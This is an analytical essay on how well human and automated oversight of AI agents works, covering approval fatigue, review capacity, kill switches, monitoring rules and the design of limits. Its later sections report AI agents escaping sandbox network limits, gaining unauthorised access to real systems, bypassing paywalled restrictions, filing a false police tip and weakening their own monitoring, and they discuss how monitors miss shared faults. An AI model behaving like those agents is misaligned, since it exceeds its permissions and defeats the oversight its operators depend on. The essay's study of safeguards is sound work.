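A general duty to let people overrule machines would have left the old confusion in place. The Überlingen case is unusual because there were only seconds to decide and two machines were coordinating, but mistaken overrides also do harm in slower work. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of an agent's wrong decisions and reverses 1.5% of its right ones. The effect on total errors depends on how often the agent is wrong.

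| Agent's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors the reviewer corrects | Right decisions the reviewer reverses | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | about 14 | about 54 |
| 10 | 6 | about 15 | about 19 |

The same reviewer nearly halves the poor agent's errors but nearly doubles the good agent's. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the reviewer helps only when the agent's error rate is above about 2.4%. If a wrongful refusal only delays a hay fever tablet but a wrongful approval can kill, the reviewer remains useful at much lower error rates.

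### Experiments that compare people, AI and both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, each of which measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, like the doctor in the prescription example.

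On average, people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One research team used the same set-up to test people, an AI, and the two together on several tasks. At telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

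*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, published in 2024, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so many of the doctors with access must have rejected its better answers or not known how to get them.

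These results are a serious problem for requiring a person to be in charge of every decision, especially as AI systems outperform people at more tasks. They are weaker evidence against keeping an override for emergencies. The experiments measured average performance on routine cases, and a system that beats people on average can still make a rare mistake that any pilot or doctor would catch. The comparison with the better of the person and the system also assumes that someone knows in advance which one is better.

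The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had told participants in any condition whether their answers were right. A typical study was a single session of 30 cases with no practice. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With explanations and feedback, they did 0.3 standard deviations better, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out a loss.

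None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. But it makes sense that explanations mislead people who have never found out when those explanations are wrong. A doctor who signs renewals for a year without learning what happened to the patients is in a similar position.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms that shows how strong automation bias (accepting a machine's output too readily) can be. The inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

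Training in the use of AI may not remove the problem. In mid-2025, a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared AI-trained doctors who received some wrong recommendations with others who received only correct ones. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk notice that appears to describe the same trial, reports that confident but wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, but it gives the comparison group as doctors without AI. If the comparison group had correct AI advice instead, the drop might mean only that the other doctors missed out on that help, not that bad advice made them worse than they would have been by themselves.

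The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work and when they already thought well of AI.

Some evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing their usual work showed much less bias, or none. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between notes written by specialists with and without the chatbot's help, so there was no sign that they copied its assessments. *What is Human in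 Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with US Military Academy and public samples, measured automation bias rates below 10% in both groups.

People who supervise AI agents have a harder task, because they must check work they did not follow. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed the defect when it made a test fail, but they often missed it and remained confident when the visible checks still passed. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

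Better displays do not necessarily make human oversight more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

**Permission requests.** Anthropic ran the largest test of this kind on its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before it ran a command. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50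 or more requests, a pattern called approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

An automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. If human mistakes were unrelated to the monitor's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it let through, but they refused six. In this test, adding human review to the monitor would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

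Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making the automated check the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they probably took less care than an engineer would with a live database. Even so, a check that stops one dangerous command in seven does not seem like a major safeguard. In the earlier online shop example, an engineer had to catch about one bad change in eight for review to ever be the cheapest option.

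Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, which is information the monitor lacks.

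Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual commands. Users may reject a plan for many reasons besides safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

### Loss of skill

An override also depends on people who can still do the job without the machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 examinations each. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

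The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed somewhat in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but Zhou warns that others may remain. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, they found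 no clear lasting gain.

The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors work without AI again. That recovery would be little help to someone who takes over when a system fails, because that person, like the Polish doctors, would have been relying on AI until then. Regular work without AI is therefore a sensible precaution, although neither study tested how much people need.

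### Legitimacy, blame and rights

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make matters worse by making flawed systems appear safe. An agency can adopt a risk score that nobody has shown to work, point to the official who makes the final decision, and avoid asking whether it should use the score at all.

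*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment that supports Green's first point. People who saw an algorithm's risk score did not make more accurate decisions than before, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions grew.

A weak check on a bad score is better than none if the agency would have used the score anyway. But if the promise of human review is what persuades a legislature or regulator to allow the system, the weak check has increased the risk. Green would require agencies first to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and then to give the public a chance to review the plan. The burden of proof is the same as in a safety case, and the main objection is practical. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that compliance with oversight rules is difficult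 to test, so a demanding rule could also block systems that would help people.

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame for misjudging a stuck valve. A control room light had indicated that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the command to close had been sent. Dykstra's "liability sink" applies the same idea to AI agents.

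Sometimes the operator is partly to blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver had a real chance to brake, and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and done little to keep its drivers attentive, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Courts can also hold people other than the operator responsible. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the company responsible for air traffic control at Überlingen, three of them managers. Elish's pattern is therefore a common danger but not inevitable, and the remedy is to match each person's responsibility to the control they had.

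These disputes are easier to settle if people separate two kinds of reason for letting a person override a system. The first is that the person catches errors, which no longer applies if the system is more accurate without that person. The second is accountability and rights, which can justify an override even then. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a condition called tracing, under which a system's behaviour must lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people affected by certain fully automated decisions can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Someone who loses welfare payments may reasonably want a person to hear their case, even if the algorithm is right more often than the official.

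The two reasons call for different arrangements. To catch errors in warfarin renewals, a doctor has to check them before the drug reaches the patient. A right to be heard usually requires an appeal afterwards to an official who can change the outcome, and doesn't require anyone to approve the thousands of decisions that nobody disputes. An official who signs everything neither catches errors nor gives anyone a hearing. If a rule keeps a person in charge for reasons of dignity and this makes decisions less accurate, whoever writes the rule should admit that.

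### What makes a reviewer effective

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Their conditions for intervening are close to those of Dykstra and of Sterz and colleagues, but they add that people monitoring a system must notice the relevant information and interpret it correctly. They also distinguish between immediate oversight of single decisions, slower review of the whole system, and checks that the organisation follows the rules.

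They apply this to air traffic control, where AI predicts flight paths and suggests ways to avoid collisions. The table lists their example alongside tests that a regulator could run on a practice that uses the prescription agent.

| What reviewers need | In air traffic control | A test for the prescription agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Controllers compare the AI's predictions with radar, flight records and pilots' reports | Plant errors that show up in the blood tests but not in the agent's summary |
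| Few enough alerts | Supervisors watch each controller's workload and split busy areas of airspace | Compare the share of errors caught at the start and end of a shift |
| Practice | Controllers are highly trained and work with the traffic continuously | Have doctors handle a set of cases with the agent switched off |
| Authority to refuse | Controllers can override a suggestion or disable a faulty tool | Check how often managers reversed refusals, and whether doctors who refused lost pay |

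The controllers' main advantage is that oversight is part of their work. They already know the traffic situation when the AI makes a suggestion, whereas a doctor who opens the two-hundredth renewal starts with no knowledge of the case. Even so, Gaube and colleagues list heavy workload and unclear responsibility between controllers and supervisors as ways the controllers' oversight could fail.

As in the supplier's safety case, the most important test is to plant errors in ordinary work without telling the reviewers when. To show with 95% confidence that doctors catch at least 90% of harmful renewals, a regulator would need 29 planted errors with no misses, or 89 with at most four misses. The errors must be rare and realistic. At one planted error per 100 renewals, 89 errors would take 8,900 renewals, which is practical for a large hospital group but slow for a single practice. If a doctor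 missed a planted error, auditors would have to stop the renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

Regulators should also measure the harm that reviewers do. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one method, which is to record a person's own judgement before they see the AI's output, then count how often wrong output makes them abandon a correct answer. Counting the correct outputs that people reject shows whether the override makes a good system worse. Running the same cases through the agent alone, the doctor alone and the two together would show whether the doctor improves the result.

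When software decides which cases people see, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring detection across all problems, including those the automated monitor never passes on. If the monitor flags 80% of harmful renewals and the doctor catches 90% of those, the doctor stops only 72% of the total. A supplier that reported only the 90% figure would imply that 10% of harmful renewals get through, when 28% do.

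A good test result can also go out of date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back, so a test in the first month may not predict behaviour in the second year. Regulators could require a new test each year and whenever the model or the workload changes, and give the override credit only for the catch rate that the latest test supports. If doctors failed the test, the supplier would have to prove that the agent was safe enough without their oversight, or keep it away from drugs such as warfarin. If the FAA had required such a test of the 737 MAX, with ordinary crews and a realistic set of alarms, Boeing would have had to defend its four-second assumption before the aircraft carried passengers.

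## Does a right to intervene still work when systems act faster than people can review?

Boeing's assumption was wrong by seconds, with two trained pilots flying one aircraft. A company that runs AI agents faces a bigger mismatch between the speed of the system and the speed of human review, because the agents can take thousands of actions an hour. Whether people can still override them depends on how many harmful actions reach a reviewer and how much more the agents do before someone stops them.

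### Review capacity

Suppose a large retailer's agents take 50,000 consequential actions a day, such as paying refunds, changing customers' accounts and ordering stock. Twenty employees review these actions, and each can examine 200 a day, which allows 2.4 minutes per action in an eight-hour shift. The retailer's review capacity, the number of actions its people can examine properly in a given time, is 4,000 a day, or 8% of the total.

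If the reviewers check a random 8% of actions and catch 80% of the harmful ones they see, they stop 6.4% of all harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, there are 50 harmful actions a day, and the reviewers stop about three. Checking every action would take 250 reviewers, who would still miss ten harmful ones a day.

An automated monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that flags or blocks suspect actions. It helps the reviewers make better choices about which actions to examine. Suppose it flags 5% of actions, or 2,500 a day, and these include 90% of the harmful ones. The reviewers have time to examine all 2,500, so they stop 72% of the harmful actions (0.90 × 0.80), which is 36 of the 50, compared with three for the same staff without the monitor.

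They also have time for 1,500 more reviews, which they should spend on a random sample of what the monitor let through. Reviewing this sample would stop almost no harmful actions, since it would turn up only about one every eight days, or four a month. But if the monitor caught only half of the harmful actions, the sample would turn up about 19 a month, and without it the retailer might never learn that its monitor was poor.

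The monitor helps only while reviewers can keep up with the actions it flags. If the retailer's agents took 500,000 actions a day, the monitor would flag 25,000 and the 20 reviewers could read 16% of them. They would then stop only about 11.5% of harmful actions, even though the monitor and the reviewers were as accurate as before. To keep up, the retailer would need to hire 105 more reviewers or have the monitor flag far fewer actions, which would probably make it miss more harmful ones.

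All of these numbers assume that an action waits until a reviewer has decided. If the agents act without waiting, people can only reverse completed actions or halt the system. At 50,000 actions a day, the agents take about 20 actions in 35 seconds and about 1,040 in the 30 minutes a team might need to investigate an alarm. Normally, only one of those 1,040 would be harmful, but people usually want to halt a system because something has changed. If a faulty update made half of the agents' actions harmful, they would take about 520 harmful actions before a halt at 30 minutes and about ten before a halt at 35 seconds.

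### Rules built around human speed

Nuclear engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Under the British nuclear regulator's Safety Assessment Principles, automatic systems should handle any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, without relying on operators. Operators can press a button much faster than that, but they need time to work out which one to press while dozens of alarms sound and instruments may be wrong. The principles also advise designing a plant so that staff can always start a safety system but cannot cancel one that is acting correctly. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the operators wrongly thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow within minutes, and about half of the core melted.

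Cars need a much shorter time limit. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it signals the driver and keeps driving. If the driver has not responded after 10 seconds, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, and it cannot move off again without the driver's input. If a crash is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver to take over.

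At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds, so it must be able to drive that far safely without help. Ten seconds is enough to grab the wheel but not always to understand a confusing scene. The automatic stop therefore matters more than the exact length of the warning, because it protects drivers who are asleep as well as those who are slow to respond.

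Financial markets are the closest comparison to AI agents, since trading software can also do great damage through many small actions. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had installed new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth ran old code that kept sending orders without registering that the market had already filled them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse.

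The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. US rules had required brokers since 2011 to have automatic controls that reject orders above preset limits, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under those rules. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

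A kill switch would have helped Knight only once somebody decided to use it, and the firm's staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the fault. A working $2 million limit would have started blocking orders almost immediately, without anyone having to understand the problem.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, while slowing the development of Astra, OpenAI described a rule for its own research that also gives people 30 minutes. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or word fragment. They pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects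 them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

These two periods are separate, so up to an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* treats them as one. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as a requirement, which is a little stronger than OpenAI's wording.

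The best part of the rule is its burden of proof. It applies a cannot-rule-out standard within minutes, so a team still arguing about an alarm when time runs out has to pause the run. Staff don't need to prove that the model has done something dangerous, and nobody can keep the run going just by asking for more analysis.

Under OpenAI's rule, the suspect activity can continue for the 30 minutes, without the kind of automatic systems that keep a nuclear reactor safe while its operators think. OpenAI could instead pause the activity as soon as the alarm sounds and restart it if the alarm proves false. If a training run costs $1 million a day, a false alarm that stops it for 30 minutes wastes about $21,000. If one alarm in 20 is real, the 19 false ones waste about $400,000, so pausing first is worthwhile whenever another 30 minutes of a real breach would do more damage than that. A model with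 Astra's hacking abilities could easily do that much damage outside its sandbox, so OpenAI should probably pause first for the highest-priority alarms.

Monitoring adds an average of 20% to computing costs, though the figure varies a great deal between tasks. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers. For a business with many agents, monitoring is cheap compared with human review. If the retailer spent $10,000 a day on computing for its agents, monitoring would add $2,000 a day. Hiring enough people to read every action, at $300 a day each, would cost $75,000 a day.

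The arrangement soon failed. On 20 September, an agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to a chatbot on the public internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

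The monitoring was faster than OpenAI's target, and the failure came afterwards. If the alert had the highest priority, the August rule called for a pause about two hours before staff paused the run. The three-minute acknowledgement also shows a weakness in any rule that pauses a run only when nobody responds to an alert, as in OpenAI's safety guidelines for training, because an employee can respond at once without deciding anything. It would be safer to stop the countdown to an automatic pause only when someone has recorded a reason for letting the run continue.

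OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), it planned to resume after checking its fixes and completing more adversarial testing. It decided to start a fresh run rather than resume training the model involved.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and can stop them. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene, a figure that excludes any time between the agent's harmful action and that decision. If staff had decided to stop the September run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, and this system had worked, the agent would have had access to the chatbot for less than 16 minutes instead of about two hours and 40 minutes. The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's research infrastructure,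 so it does not establish how quickly the company could halt agents run by its customers.

If Control Room goes down, model output stops. Train brakes work similarly: air pressure holds them off, and they clamp on if a hose bursts. A fault then delays the company's research but does not leave a model running with no means of stopping it. September's automatic stop evidently did not work this way. Regular drills are the only way to find out whether a stop works. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 drills in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the stop fails less than once in 100 attempts. That would take almost six years at one drill a week, or about ten months if a company automated the drills and ran one every day.

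Lawmakers have also proposed ways to stop AI systems. Stan reports that a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the US homeland security secretary order companies to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while a bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave control of the shutdown with the companies. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order directing the state government to pursue a shutdown mechanism for the most capable models and to test it regularly. Some experts think such a mechanism would not be enough, because large models run in data centres around the world, some of which the developer may not control. Regular testing is the most useful part of these proposals, because on 19 September OpenAI would have complied with a law that only required it to have an automatic stop.

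### Slow detection

A fast stop is useless while nobody knows that there is anything to stop. The number of actions that a system takes before a halt is

actions per minute × (minutes to detect the problem + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

Companies can shorten the last two with better rules and engineering. Detection is harder to shorten because a harmful action can look much like an ordinary one, and detection can easily take longer than everything else combined.

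Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The company found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The scan missed some of the transcripts with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth case that had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

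Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this picked out. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or worse severity. People could not have done this alone, because a reviewer who read 200 transcripts a day would need 46,000 working days, or about 200 years, to read the 9.2 million.

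Finding all four known cases is encouraging but limited evidence that the search works. Even if the four were a random sample of all such cases, a search that misses about half of them would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it designed the search. And the reviewer was Claude, which might overlook the same things in a transcript that Claude overlooked when it acted.

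A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local government agencies. For example, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the hacking cases.

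Fortune reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Part of such a delay can come after detection. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and that the authorities did not hear of it until September.

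The table applies these delays to the retailer's agents, which take 50,000 actions a day.

| Situation | Time to detect | Time from detection to halt | Actions before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August rule, using all the time it allows | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | about 2,100 |
| The incident of 20 September | 12 minutes | 2.5 hours | about 5,600 |
| The same incident with an immediate decision and a 35-second stop | 12 minutes | under 4 minutes | about 540 |
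| A problem that stays hidden for two months | 60 days | 35 seconds | about 3 million |

In the last row, replacing the 35-second stop with an instant one would prevent 20 of the three million actions, while detecting the problem a day earlier would prevent 50,000. A company that advertises its stop time without publishing its detection times therefore omits the more important number. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a similar gap, since it requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies but sets no deadline for doing so.

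Detection also depends on a working monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring while carrying out a task. An agent should therefore have no permission to change the system that monitors it, and a monitor that stops reporting should trigger a stop, just as an alarm would.

### Slower systems and fewer approvals

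The simplest way to restore human control is to slow the system to a pace people can review. If the retailer allowed its agents only 4,000 actions a day, the reviewers could approve every one in advance. They would have the authority, time, evidence and working interface that Dykstra considers necessary for a meaningful intervention. The retailer would not need a monitor that might share the agents' faults, provided the reviewers looked at the original records instead of an AI summary.

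If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the slowed agents would attempt four harmful actions a day, and an average of 0.8 would get past the reviewers. The fast system, with the monitor and 50,000 actions a day, would let 14 through. Most of that difference comes from the slowed agents doing less. The slowed system lets through 0.20 harmful actions per 1,000 and the fast system 0.28, so full review is only slightly safer per action. If each of the 46,000 lost actions was worth $1 to the retailer, slowing down would pay only if a harmful action cost more than about $3,500 on average.

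That makes slowing down a poor choice for ordinary refunds and a good one for a new agent with access to a power grid. It also suits the early weeks of any system, when nobody knows yet whether the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions or 40%. It cannot work where the task has to be done fast, such as defending a network against an automated attack, because a person who had to approve each step would respond too late. And a reviewer with 200 similar forms a day may stop reading them, as users of Claude Code did, in which case the extra time does little good.

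Requiring approval only for irreversible actions makes better use of people's attention. If 2% of the retailer's actions are irreversible, such as deleting records or signing contracts, that is 1,000 a day. Each reviewer would get 50 and could spend almost ten minutes on each. These reviews meet all the conditions for a meaningful intervention. For the other 49,000 actions, people can only reverse a decision afterwards, which helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. A wrong refund is easy to recover the next day but may be impossible to recover two months later, after the customer has closed the account.

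The difficult part is sorting actions by whether they can be reversed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company told it to post the results of a test only to Slack, an internal chat service, but the test's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and built on it. A simple rule might have classed posting as reversible because software can delete a post in a second, but deleting a post doesn't make people forget what they have read.

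OpenAI also found that a series of steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve, even when each step looks acceptable. An agent at the retailer might raise a customer's refund limit, change the delivery address and then issue a refund. Staff do each of these things every day, but together they could amount to theft. A rule applied to one action at a time would never send any of them to a person for review.

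If an AI model decides which actions need human review, and it shares the agent's faults, it will misjudge the same actions. Suppose both use the same model and both take a forged email from a supplier as genuine. The agent changes the supplier's bank details, the sorting model treats this as a routine update, and no reviewer sees it. Fixed rules in ordinary code are more dependable here. The retailer could withhold the password for changing bank details from its agents, so that any such change had to go through a person, however convincing the email was.

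### Automatic stops and limits set in advance

A third answer is to let an automated monitor stop the system and have people decide whether to restart it. OpenAI adopted a version of this for its long-running model. The monitor follows the whole session instead of single actions, and it can pause the session and alert the user if the model seems to be getting around a restriction. The user examines what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

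OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Because OpenAI had built the monitor from the same failures it replayed, the test is better evidence that the safeguards catch repeats of old problems than that they catch new ones.

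A major advantage of this arrangement is that people no longer have to act quickly. The monitor can stop the system within seconds, and a person can then take as long as they need to examine it while it is off. The person also has real authority, because the system cannot restart until they agree. But they need evidence other than the agent's own account of what it did. It must also be safe to pause the system, which is true of one that issues refunds but not of an insulin pump.

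It also matters who decides whether to restart an agent after an alarm stops it. A user who has waited all night for the agent to finish a task has a strong reason to call the alarm false. Sterz and colleagues count suitable intentions among the conditions for effective oversight, and someone with a deadline may not have them. The user could reasonably restart the agent after minor stops, but a security team should make the decision after serious ones.

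False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If one harmless action in 10,000 halted all the retailer's agents, there would be about five false halts a day. If each took 30 minutes to investigate, the agents would be idle for two and a half hours a day, and managers would soon ask for a less sensitive monitor. OpenAI reports that it started with cautious settings and has been tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. A company that does this should publish how many real problems the monitor still catches after each change, because interruptions would also fall if the monitor were missing more real problems.

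Pausing only the affected agent would interrupt much less work. If the retailer ran 100 agents with equal workloads, the same five false alarms would take up 0.1% of their combined working time. The retailer could then tolerate the false alarms from a far more sensitive monitor, and keep the general halt for signs that many agents had the same problem.

This arrangement is the most exposed to faults that the monitor shares with the agents, because people act only after the monitor does. Suppose the retailer's monitor catches 90% of planted errors, but half of the real harmful actions come from misunderstandings it shares with the agents, and it catches only 30% of those. Its true detection rate is then 60%. If reviewers catch 80% of what they see, the share of harmful actions stopped falls from 72% to 48%. Reviewers couldn't tell this from their screens, because they would see only fewer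 alarms, which usually look like good news.

A monitor built on a different model by a different team would probably share fewer faults with the agents, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. Reading the agents' written reasoning can also help, but according to The Next Web, OpenAI found that doing so does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent. The random sample of unflagged actions is the best protection because it is the only one of these measures that can reveal a fault nobody has thought of.

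The last possibility is for people to set limits before the system starts. The retailer's managers could cap total refunds at $20,000 an hour, restrict the agents to approved websites and suppliers, and forbid them to sign contracts. Ordinary code would then block anything outside these limits. The managers would have the authority to set the limits, as much time as they liked to decide on them, and evidence from past operations. But they would know nothing about the particular customer whose refund the cap later blocks, so someone would still have to handle exceptions and complaints.

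Unlike a monitor, a cap doesn't have to recognise harm. If an agent misinterprets its task and the monitor repeats the error, the agent still cannot pay out more than $20,000 in an hour. The largest possible loss from refunds is therefore the cap multiplied by the time until somebody notices. If detection took two months, or 1,440 hours, the retailer could lose $28.8 million. To keep the loss below $1 million, it would need to detect the problem within 50 hours or lower the cap to about $700 an hour. The right cap therefore depends on how long problems have actually stayed hidden, not on how fast the stop button works.

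Caps on quantity protect against damage that builds up, as it did at Knight Capital, but do little when a single action can cause the harm. The false police tip was one form, well within any sensible hourly limit, and only a rule against submitting forms on unapproved websites would have blocked it. After finding such cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This limit is crude and makes some tests less realistic, but it works without human monitoring.

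People can also only set the limits they think of, and they will miss some. Knight had thought of the right one but failed to connect it. Limits therefore work best as a base for the other measures, which then have less to do. The retailer might cap what its agents can spend and reach, and let the monitor pause anything suspicious among the reversible actions. Its 20 reviewers would approve the thousand irreversible actions a day, examine what the monitor had paused, and spend any remaining time on the random sample. They would no longer be trying to keep up with the agents. If the sample showed that the monitor was missing too much, or a drill showed that the stop had failed, the retailer would have to slow the agents to a pace its people could follow until it had fixed the fault.
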